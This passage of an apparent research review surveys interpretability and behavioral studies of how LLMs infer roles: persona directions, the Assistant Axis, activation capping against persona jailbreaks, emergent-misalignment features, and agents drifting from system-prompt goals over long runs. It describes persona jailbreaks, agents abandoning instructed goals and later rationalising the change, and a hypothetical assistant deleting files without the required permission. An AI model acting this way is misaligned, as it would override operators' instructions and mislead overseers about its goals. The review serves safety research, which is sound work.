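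Changing only the tags, while keeping the instructions in the same order, removes position from the comparison. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested two conflicting instructions in a single user message, and again with the first in a system message and the second in a user message. Moving the first instruction into a system message raised compliance with it by 20 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. So the system tag does affect gpt-oss-20b's behavior when it comes first, even though the probe barely registered it at token 100. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports a reversal similar to Llama's. At the start of the prompt, an operator's instruction won less often in a real system message than as labeled text in a user message, in 24 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Because models vary this much, the position result from gpt-oss-20b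 may not apply to others.

Intervening on the probe's own direction has not settled whether that direction controls behavior. Mogford replicated part of the study on a single consumer graphics card and found that steering along it hardly changed behavior. Steering along a direction built to change behavior also had little effect, so the test had too little power. Patching did change behavior, but so did random changes of the same size. One of the original study's authors replied that the probe directions measure a downstream trace of the inferred role, not its cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that a direction can predict behavior well without changing it much. The direction that best separated cases where the model followed the system from cases where it followed the user raised compliance with the system only from 13% to 16%, while the average of four less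 accurate directions raised it to 53%.

The best causal evidence concerns how models distinguish their own text from everyone else's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical neutral passages in assistant, user or system messages and asked 25 models who had written them. Thirteen models had distinct activations for assistant messages, and only seven, all among those thirteen, could identify the messages as their own. In six of the seven, Li and colleagues replaced the activations along eight directions per layer with those from the same passage in a user message. The models then attributed at most 7% of their own messages to themselves. The reverse edit made them attribute user messages to themselves, though to widely varying degrees. In some models the edits also changed who acted as the setter in a number-guessing game that involved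 no questions about authorship. In the one model where Li and colleagues matched token positions, the difference in activations remained, so role tags can have an effect of their own when style gives no clue.

The models distinguished system text from user text much more weakly. Switching a passage between those two roles changed their next-token predictions only about one to three times as much as changing a single ordinary word in the sentence before it. A standing instruction's priority depends on this distinction, but none of these studies tested whether editing the models' representation of it changes obedience.

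## Persona directions and features inside the model

Role probes detect which speaker a model attributes a passage to, but not which character the model is playing. To look for internal states that represent this character, researchers compute directions that separate the model's activations for contrasting characters. They may instead train a second network to split activations into features, then check which features relate to character.

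### How to extract a persona direction

To find the direction for a trait, researchers prompt a model to answer questions with the trait and without it, then subtract one set of average activations from the other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, defines the direction for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

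where $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the responses with and without the trait, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average residual stream over the tokens of response $x$.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the averages were (5, 2) for a hurried engineer and (2, −2) for a patient one. The direction is the difference, (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. A new response's position along it is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The hurried average is at 4.6 and the patient one at −0.4. A response with activations (4, 1) is at 3.2, so it is closer to the hurried engineer.

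The method follows *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. They used such directions to monitor and steer traits like sycophancy, and to detect character changes after fine-tuning.

The score along a persona direction should also vary with how strongly a prompt describes the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tests this with system prompts that express each trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level. The scores along the trait's direction rose roughly linearly with the level. They therefore track the strength specified in the prompt, but part of the rise could come from the prompts' wording.

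The direction captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of responses. If the hurried engineer writes in short sentences, the direction will partly encode sentence length.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied this method to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to help draw up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. They gave each role five system prompts and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which produced 1,200 responses per role. A judge model rated how fully each response played the role. They then averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a vector for each role.

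In all three models, these vectors differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along this direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default assistant was almost at the same end as the consultants.

The *Assistant Axis* is the model's average activations when it answers as itself minus its average activations across all fully played roles. It points in much the same direction as the one along which the roles vary most. On ordinary chat responses, the directions that separate roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

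Steering along the axis changed how fully the models took on a role. Qwen normally kept its own identity when a system prompt told it to be an economist. Asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role.

Steering the models toward the assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, 65% to 89% of these jailbreaks produced harmful responses, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the same questions without a persona. The steered models often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

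The axis also affected base models, which have had no post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B toward the assistant, both more often completed "My job is to" with supportive or professional work, such as therapy or consulting. The axis therefore seems to draw partly on kinds of people that models learn about in pre-training.

### Which conversations cause drift

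To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with three models as the user. The three tested models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices. All three drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

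Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures and demands that they describe their inner experience moved them away from it.

The models drifted less in coding conversations than in therapy-like ones, which suggests that content is a more likely cause than length. If the number of turns were the cause, the drift should be similar in both. The tested models also had no system prompt, so later text had no standing instruction to dilute.

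Drift could also reverse as a conversation got longer. In one case, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker involved in insider trading, which moved it far from the assistant persona. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Dilution of the jailbreak could have contributed to this recovery, but it wouldn't make Qwen move away or back depending on the type of question.

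The comparison between subjects may not control for length, because Lu and colleagues matched conversations by turn and do not report matching them by token count. The simulated users were supposed to keep nearly every message to two sentences, so any large difference in length would come mainly from the tested models' responses. Responses with code may well have been longer than responses to a distressed user, which token counts would confirm or rule out. If they were longer, the most stable conversations were also among the longest, which would strengthen the case against length as the explanation.

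Lu and colleagues also tried to predict a model's position from the user's latest message. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous response. They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

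The low figure for change makes that conclusion less certain. If position depended only on the latest message plus random noise, and successive messages were unrelated, the change between two responses would have twice the variance of the position. The latest message would then explain about half as large a share of the change, or 27% to 39%. The figure of 10% is much lower, probably because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. A message about eigenvalues mainly identifies the conversation as technical, and technical conversations stay near the assistant. The regression is therefore good evidence that the subject matters, but weaker evidence that the latest message matters more than the rest of the conversation. Repeating the regression within each subject, with the number of tokens so far as a second predictor, would test both points.

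Fifteen turns is also short for coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions, so models that are stable in short coding conversations may still drift in longer ones.

### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token, whether or not the model has drifted. Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping* to act only when the model's position falls below a threshold:

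$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Although the method is called a cap, it sets a minimum position along the axis. With a threshold of 5, an activation at position 3 gives $3 - 5 = -2$, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves it up to 5. An activation at 7 does not change, because the smaller of $7 - 5 = 2$ and 0 is 0.

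The researchers capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of the network. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in responses from both the default assistant and the other roles. Harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller.

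Capping also changed several conversations in which the models had drifted. In one, Qwen promised to stay forever with a user who was withdrawing from other people. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Qwen remained supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

These results are fairly good evidence that some prompts affect behavior through a state related to character. The jailbreaks explicitly assign a persona, and raising the model's position along the axis removes much of their effect. Dilution is an unlikely cause, since the same questions without a persona rarely produced harmful responses. But the cap's threshold is close to the default assistant's average position, so the cap probably raises many ordinary responses as well as correcting drift. This could make a model safer for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak's persona.

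A model's position along the axis also predicts its behavior only moderately well. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn, then asked it a harmful question. Its position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. The axis measures how far the model is from its usual character, but not which character it has become. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses.

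### Features that affect character

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a very large set. A *feature* is one of these directions together with how active it is at a token. Researchers must choose the characters before they compute a persona direction, whereas an autoencoder finds features without labels, and researchers interpret them afterward by looking at the texts that activate them. One persona direction may combine tone, subject and attitude, which an autoencoder can often split into separate features.

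In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used features to study why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not. From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training, steered with each one, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment.

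Adding these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. In another experiment, its activity rose when 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment tests detected no change at that level.

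The toxic persona feature suggests how a narrow influence can change unrelated behavior, an effect predicted by role inference but not by dilution. However, the influence in this case was training, not text added to a prompt. The feature also activates strongly on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona, which is the closest link to prompts.

Several of the ten features relate to sarcasm, and others to understatement or first-person narration, so not all of them look like characters. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature, so saying that the model became a toxic character oversimplifies the change.

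Later work has extended and disputed this account. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) looks for similar features in Llama and Qwen. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the field alone. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the training damages the model's general ability to represent personas. Models trained on insecure code gave answers close to the top of a rating scale, while ordinary models playing toxic characters gave more structured answers.

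In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) checked whether features followed a prompt's wording instead of the character. They had Gemma-3-4B answer as itself, play an assigned persona or write a story. They then changed "You are" in the persona prompts to "You're" or "Respond as", and kept only the features that stayed active in at least 40% of samples. About 60% of the story-specific features failed a harder test, in which the model continued an existing story instead of starting one on request. Without these checks, many features tied to the request could have been mistaken for features of the speaker.

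After this filtering, assigned personas still shared many features with the default assistant, while story characters shared very few. Danilov and colleagues also found features that mark a switch from detached answers to immersed performance. Strong emotion from a user could trigger this switch even when the prompt assigned no persona. Gemma switched immediately, so a long conversation wasn't necessary. Llama-3.1-8B drifted into the same state over several turns, so conversation length could have contributed more in its case.

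### A length-matched placeholder

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether added length could explain a change in features. The researchers gave models ambiguous stories, such as one in which a coworker and a boss exchange many emails shortly before someone else misses a promotion. The models rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". Llama-8B's average rating was 5.94, although the stories gave no clear evidence of a connection.

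They then added a reminder that began "You are an objective and analytical assistant" and told the model to consider other explanations and weigh the evidence. Llama's average rating fell to 4.90. In all three models whose features they examined, features related to analysis became more active and those related to details of the story became less active.

For comparison, Mai and colleagues replaced the reminder with a placeholder of about the same length, with instructions to read the story carefully, follow the rating scale and justify the answer. Both texts affected features related to structure and instructions, but only the reminder substantially increased the analytical features and reduced those related to the story, so length and generic instructions can't account for these changes.

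The result also has a less interesting explanation. Mai and colleagues pooled the features over the prompt's tokens, including the reminder. Words about weighing evidence will activate analytical features as the model reads them, even if they don't affect its answer. Measuring only the tokens after the reminder, or only the last token before the answer, would avoid this problem. The reminder also combines a role cue with instructions, so the test can't show which mattered.

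They tested whether the features were causal by steering with the ten that the reminder had changed most. They did this on the stories and on another task, in which the model chose a teammate from one of two groups. The groups had the same proportion of good deeds, but the prompt described more members of one group.

| Steering in Llama-8B | Chose the less-described group (neutral: 50%) | Average rating of the stories (neutral: 4) |
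|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.94 |
| Ten selected features | 35% | 4.48 |
| Ten random features | 29% | 5.31 |
| A random direction of the same size | 15% | 5.88 |
| The selected features, reversed | 19% | 5.98 |

Steering the selected features had the largest effect, but steering ten random ones produced two thirds of that effect on the choice of group and 43% of it on the ratings. The reminder had changed the random features less, which would usually make the steering weaker. Reversing the selected features should have made the errors worse, but it barely changed the answers and made many more of them invalid. Without the random-feature control, the improvement would have looked much more specific to analytical thinking.

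### How deeply a model adopts a persona

A model can speak as a character without acting on the character's values. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately with 30 tests. Its adoption depth score measures how consistently the model speaks as the persona, including when a user tells it to stop. Its value drift score measures how far the model's answers move toward harm and misalignment. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

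The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1 as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books.

| How GPT-4.1 received the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus instructions to use his voice and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

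The extra instructions more than tripled value drift, which is hard to explain by prompt length because they added few tokens. They may have led the model to infer that it should act on Voldemort's values as well as use his name. But "answer all questions in character" is also a direct instruction, and it may have competed with the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Other personas changed how a model spoke without making it much more harmful. "Spiral", a persona that a short recursive prompt brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for adoption depth, but the model still refused all 40 harmful requests. Berczi and colleagues found no case of high value drift with low adoption depth. Adoption depth also varied between models. With the full Voldemort system prompt, it was 0.96 in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

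Although these measurements come from answers rather than activations, they affect how to interpret a persona direction. If most of the contrasting responses used to build the direction differed in voice, a model's activations could shift far along it without changing what the model does. The coding assistant might begin to sign its messages as a release engineer and still ask before every deletion. A persona direction therefore needs testing against the behavior in question as well as the model's account of who it is. The value drift score measures only change toward harm, so it wouldn't register a persona that made an assistant hastier but no more malicious.

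### From a direction to a cause

Role inference seems a natural explanation if the release engineer's description moves the coding assistant along a "hurried engineer" direction and steering the assistant back makes it ask again. There are three reasons to be careful about that explanation.

A model's position along a persona direction can shift without any change in its assigned role. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages and compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two English extractions had a similarity of 0.969, while the Spanish axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the English axis and the Swahili axis 0.378. In all 30 non-English languages, the model's default state was below the English capping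 threshold, although the model had no system prompt and was playing no role.

The assistant character may be weaker in languages with less training data, as the trend across languages suggests, or the axis may partly encode language itself. Either way, a change in position along the axis doesn't prove that the prompt suggested a new role. A prompt full of build logs and shell commands might move the coding assistant along the axis in a similar way.

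Steering can also reverse a behavior change that has nothing to do with character. Suppose the instruction adds 4 to the log odds that the assistant asks before deleting, and its character subtracts 1. The total is 3, so the assistant asks 95% of the time. If dilution removes the instruction's whole contribution, the total falls to −1 and the assistant asks 27% of the time. Steering toward a more careful character can add 4 to the log odds and restore the original rate, even though dilution caused the drop. This fits the Bayesian reading of steering as a shift in the prior.

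Successful steering doesn't show that the researcher found the right direction. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant in nine languages, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. Steering can also change behavior by damaging the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds that the intended effect and the harm to other abilities can vary sharply with the layer and strength of steering.

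Capping is a better test than steering if the researcher sets the threshold at the assistant's position with the short prompt. In the example above, the assistant's character never changed, so the cap would do nothing and the assistant would still rarely ask. If the assistant asks again with the cap on, its position must have fallen below the threshold, and raising it back is enough to restore the behavior.

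Even then, dilution could have caused the fall, since added text can weaken both the instruction and the cues for a careful assistant. The character would still mediate the change in behavior, but the added text would not have suggested a new one. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using no system prompt, but most companies use one.

To tell context dilution apart from role inference, a researcher can measure the coding assistant's position along a persona direction with equal-length prompts featuring the hurried engineer, the patient engineer or neutral filler. Dilution should shift the position about equally far in the same direction with all three prompts, while role inference should make the positions for the two engineers fall on opposite sides of the position for the filler.

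The measurement should come from the last token before the response. Once the model has written "Deleting old builds", its activations reflect the behavior it has already begun, so a shift measured over the response could be a result of that behavior rather than its cause.

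## Drift in long conversations and agent runs

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher added the extra text all at once. In a long conversation or agent run, the prompt grows at every step, and the model itself writes much of the new text. Suppose the coding assistant spends a night clearing out old builds. By the hundredth deletion, the instruction "Ask before deleting files" might be 50,000 tokens further back in the prompt than at the start. The prompt would also contain a record of those deletions, perhaps most of them made without asking, from which the model could infer that the work is routine and that nobody objects.

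If an assistant asks the user less often by the end of an overnight run, the cause could be the number of tokens, the distance from the instruction, the assistant's own past actions or the growing evidence about its role. All four increase together, so a graph of compliance against the number of steps can't separate them. To do that, researchers have to edit the history, for example by changing what the model did while keeping the length the same.

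### A trading agent with two goals

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) made a model the portfolio manager of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent read news and messages, then bought or sold stocks. It had to choose between stocks that served the goal of low emissions and stocks that served the goal of high profits.

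The researchers put pressure on the goal in two ways. Some agents received emails and news articles that favored the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change. Other agents had to switch goals partway through. Their system prompt told them to maximize profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then to minimize emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

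The drift score compares the agent with a baseline agent that had the same goal but no pressure and no earlier phase. If $\phi$ is the fraction of the available budget that an agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, the score is

$$\text{drift} = \max(\phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{tested}},\; 0)$$

If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget in such stocks and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measures drift through inaction, where the agent fails to sell stocks left over from the profit phase.

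Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the steadiest of the four models. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 goal-switching runs, some with profit phases of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When the system prompt stated the goal very forcefully, emails and articles alone caused almost no drift, but most models still drifted after a goal switch. When an agent faces only emails and articles, its past purchases match its goal, so repeating them keeps it pursuing that goal, whereas purchases made before a switch contradict the new goal.

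To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with an equally long user message that repeated a single token. They then applied the usual pressure from emails and articles. Drift was much lower than after a real profit phase and rose only slightly with length, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. Distance and volume therefore explain little of the original drift. Competition for attention could still explain some of it, because a long record of trades in similar stocks probably draws far more attention away from the instruction than a repeated token does.

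To test the effect of past actions, they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. An agent that only continued the pattern would write more random strings, fail to use its tools and get the highest possible drift score. Scores did rise with the number of nonsense replies.

The researchers then checked whether this drift correlated with the drift in the original experiment. For the three models that drifted, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, compared with −0.48 to 0.77 for the repeated token. Each correlation came from only five lengths of the profit phase, so it had to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six did. Arike and colleagues therefore call the support for pattern-matching "only suggestive evidence". Even a high correlation would be weak support, because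 any two scores that rise with the length of the profit phase will correlate, whatever makes them rise.

The random strings also test something narrower than the original drift, because an agent that writes nonsense has stopped doing its job but hasn't started pursuing profits.

In a further test, Arike and colleagues deleted the history at the end of the profit phase but left the system prompt and the portfolio in place. Drift no longer rose significantly with the length of the phase, so a more complicated portfolio was not the cause. But deleting the history removes the extra tokens, the past actions and the evidence about the role all at once, so we can't tell from this test which of them mattered.

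### Imitation as a third explanation

Text that has repeated something many times often repeats it again, and language models learn to predict this. An agent that has bought oil stocks for 32 quarters may buy more simply because its record contains so many such purchases. This is *imitation*, in which the model repeats an earlier behavior without inferring anything about who is behaving that way or why. It can happen even when the instruction has lost no attention.

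A test in *CAPE* (2025) shows behavior close to pure imitation. Models answering a 120-item personality questionnaire normally chose option (c) only two or three times. When researchers falsified the record to show (c) as the model's answer to every earlier item, all the models chose it more often, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. A model can copy a letter without inferring what kind of person would choose it.

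Other cases are harder to classify. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. With the number of turns held constant, accuracy fell further as the fraction of errors in the history rose. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

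The model can't have been copying specific wrong answers, because each turn called for a new total. Sinha and colleagues also scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so a mistake carried over from an earlier turn didn't count against it. If the model was imitating anything, it was something as general as carelessness. Imitation that general is hard to tell apart from inferring that the text comes from someone who is bad at arithmetic.

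The belief dynamics model doesn't clearly distinguish inferring a character from just inferring a rule either, because its equation fits learning from examples in general. In both cases, the language model's past behavior is evidence about how the text will continue.

The most useful distinction is how far the change spreads. Suppose the coding assistant has deleted fifty builds without asking. Imitation predicts only that it will delete the next one without asking. Role inference also predicts wider changes, such as skipping an optional test. Under dilution, the assistant's earlier actions shouldn't matter. When only the repeated behavior changes, it makes sense to treat imitation as a third cause.

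Arike and colleagues found a little evidence that the change went beyond copying purchases. They asked the agent at the end of each run what goal it was following. After a goal switch under pressure, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But the question came after a long record of pursuing profits, so the agent may just have been summarizing what it had done.

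In one answer after a profit phase of 64 quarters, Claude 3.5 Haiku accurately described both phases of its instructions, including the order to ignore growth once the fund reached $5 billion. It then said that criticism from stakeholders had led to a more balanced approach, and that it was now selecting investments only for their financial returns. The instruction was therefore still available to the model, though it may have had less influence. The explanation resembles a story about a firm that changed its approach, which fits role inference better than imitation, but a model's account of its own behavior may not reflect the cause.

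### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They scored drift by the agent's current holdings, from 0 when all the money is in stocks that fit the goal to 1 when none of it is. In the basic setting, the agents had to maximize profits for 30 quarters while messages urged them to protect the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted, but Qwen3-235B and the newer GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed almost no drift.

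The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had the other models take over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Models that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Length probably doesn't explain the drift, because the same models had already traded for 30 quarters under similar pressure without drifting.

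Besides the record of past actions, the new agent inherits a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. It also inherits messages praising the change of direction, which the simulation sends once an agent drifts. The new agent could reasonably infer from those messages that the firm now wants something different from what the system prompt says. Keeping GPT-4o mini's trades but removing the praise would show how much of the inherited drift depends on the praise.

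Menon and colleagues also tested histories with a goal switch, in which the agent had to minimize emissions first and then maximize profits. GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and ten more quarters before a newer model took over. After a 16-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently eliminated drift within ten quarters. After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 did, and most models had higher drift scores.

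Menon and colleagues suggest that context length may influence drift. But the 32-quarter history also contained twice as many quarters spent pursuing the other goal as the 16-quarter one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of examples. Adding neutral text to the 16-quarter history until it matched the length of the 32-quarter one would separate them.

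When the agents failed, most of them put new money into profitable stocks, as the system prompt required, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. This also limits what imitation can explain, because copying the earlier purchases would have meant buying more environmental stocks. The agents may have imitated a habit of not selling, or they may not have realized that they were supposed to sell. The second possibility has some support, because in the takeover experiment without a goal switch, GPT-5-mini struggled to eliminate drift until the researchers stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

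In another test, Menon and colleagues used each model's own history of maximizing profits for 15 quarters. They then rewrote the system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal, without adding any message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably, so 15 quarters of contrary text did not prevent every model from following the new instruction. For the models that failed, the cause could be competition, imitation or an inference that the established goal still applied.

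A model's tendency to rank system text above user text was a poor predictor of drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt far more often than the Gemini models did, yet it drifted in several settings where they didn't. So a model can recognize whose instruction has priority and still drift. The setting also matters, since most of the same models recovered well from inherited drift in a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first.

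Coding agents also seem to respond more reliably to the content of a run than to its length. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents violated their system prompts more often when pressured with appeals to a value such as security or privacy. Violations also rose with the number of steps, but much less consistently.

### Replacing a model's earlier replies

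Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models 627 tasks, such as mathematics problems, coding and summaries, and revealed the requirements over several messages. All five models scored lower than when they received the full task at once, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see how much the models' own replies contributed to the drop, the researchers replayed the same user messages, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

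Removing the content of the replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 across 2,973 conversations, but it also shortened the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore added a version for 264 conversations that repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply had as many words as the original.

| Comparison | What differs | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Short neutral replies vs. original replies | Content and length | +0.069 |
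| Neutral replies of equal length vs. original replies | Content | +0.068 |
| Neutral replies of equal length vs. short neutral replies | Length | −0.001 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from removing the content. The confidence interval for the effect of length runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a small effect is still possible. Li and colleagues matched lengths by counting words separated by spaces, and the number of tokens often differed substantially. Each reply had at most 1,000 tokens, so the result may not apply to agent runs with 100,000 tokens or more.

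A failed answer can also improve just because the model gets another try. To control for this, Li and colleagues regenerated the final answer without editing the history in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B. The short and long neutral replies still scored higher than these regenerated answers, by 0.358 and 0.367 respectively.

The averages combine gains and losses. Across the full set of conversations, replacing the models' earlier replies with short neutral ones raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling functions but lowered them by 0.133 on coding, where earlier drafts were probably useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies. On tasks graded pass or fail, the edit turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures.

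Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where revealing the task gradually had hurt the result. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score, although most replacements made no difference. The effect of replacing a reply had almost no correlation with its distance from the final request (−0.005).

These experiments show that the content of a model's replies affects its later performance, but several processes could be responsible. An early wrong answer could compete with details that the user gives later. The model could also imitate the form of its previous answer, or infer that it has already settled on a solution. A series of "Acknowledged" replies also implies a role, that of an assistant that waits for all the details before answering, which is a good strategy on these tasks. The outcome was a task score, which can't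 show whether the model's character changed.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that GPT-5.2 carried over from its earlier replies in real conversations. In one case, a user asked for code with a different method, and the new code kept a setting that applied only to the old one. They found such errors in 104 of 729 responses. For the 96 in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated encyclopedia text or code of the same length and generated the response again, and all 96 errors disappeared.

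Length alone therefore can't have caused these errors. But the perfect result is unsurprising, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there. Counting all errors in the new responses, including new ones, would have better tested whether the filler did harm.

In one of the new responses, GPT-5.2 apologized that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and described them as unrelated garbage. The filler was nothing like its usual writing, but the model treated it as its own, presumably because it appeared in the assistant's turns. The tags seem to have outweighed the style here, although earlier work with role probes had shown that the opposite could happen. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may give special weight to text they regard as their own. Past actions would then be stronger evidence about the role than the same actions by someone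 else.

### Where long conversations settle

Some studies follow a conversation without replacing any of its history. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned seven models characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, then talked to them for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were series of practical requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or an itinerary for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at several points and asked the same test questions at each.

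The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and the models' answers became more like those they gave with no assigned character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two sets of answers. Within the conversations, the characters faded faster when the requests were practical, even after the researchers controlled for token counts. Larger models kept their characters better, but even the largest drifted.

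Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation may dilute the description of the character. Dilution predicts a return to the model's default behavior, so it fits this result better than it fits the trading experiments. But the amount of text doesn't explain why practical requests speed up the change. Role inference does, because a request for a shortbread recipe is more likely to be addressed to an assistant than to a vampire, and every helpful answer makes the assistant a more likely author of the next reply. Competition could also explain this, since a request for clear instructions conflicts with a theatrical style.

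The models didn't return to their defaults in every respect. At the start, models with assigned characters refused harmless questions more often than models without them, and after long interviews about the character they refused even more often. If the characters had simply faded, these refusals should have become less common.

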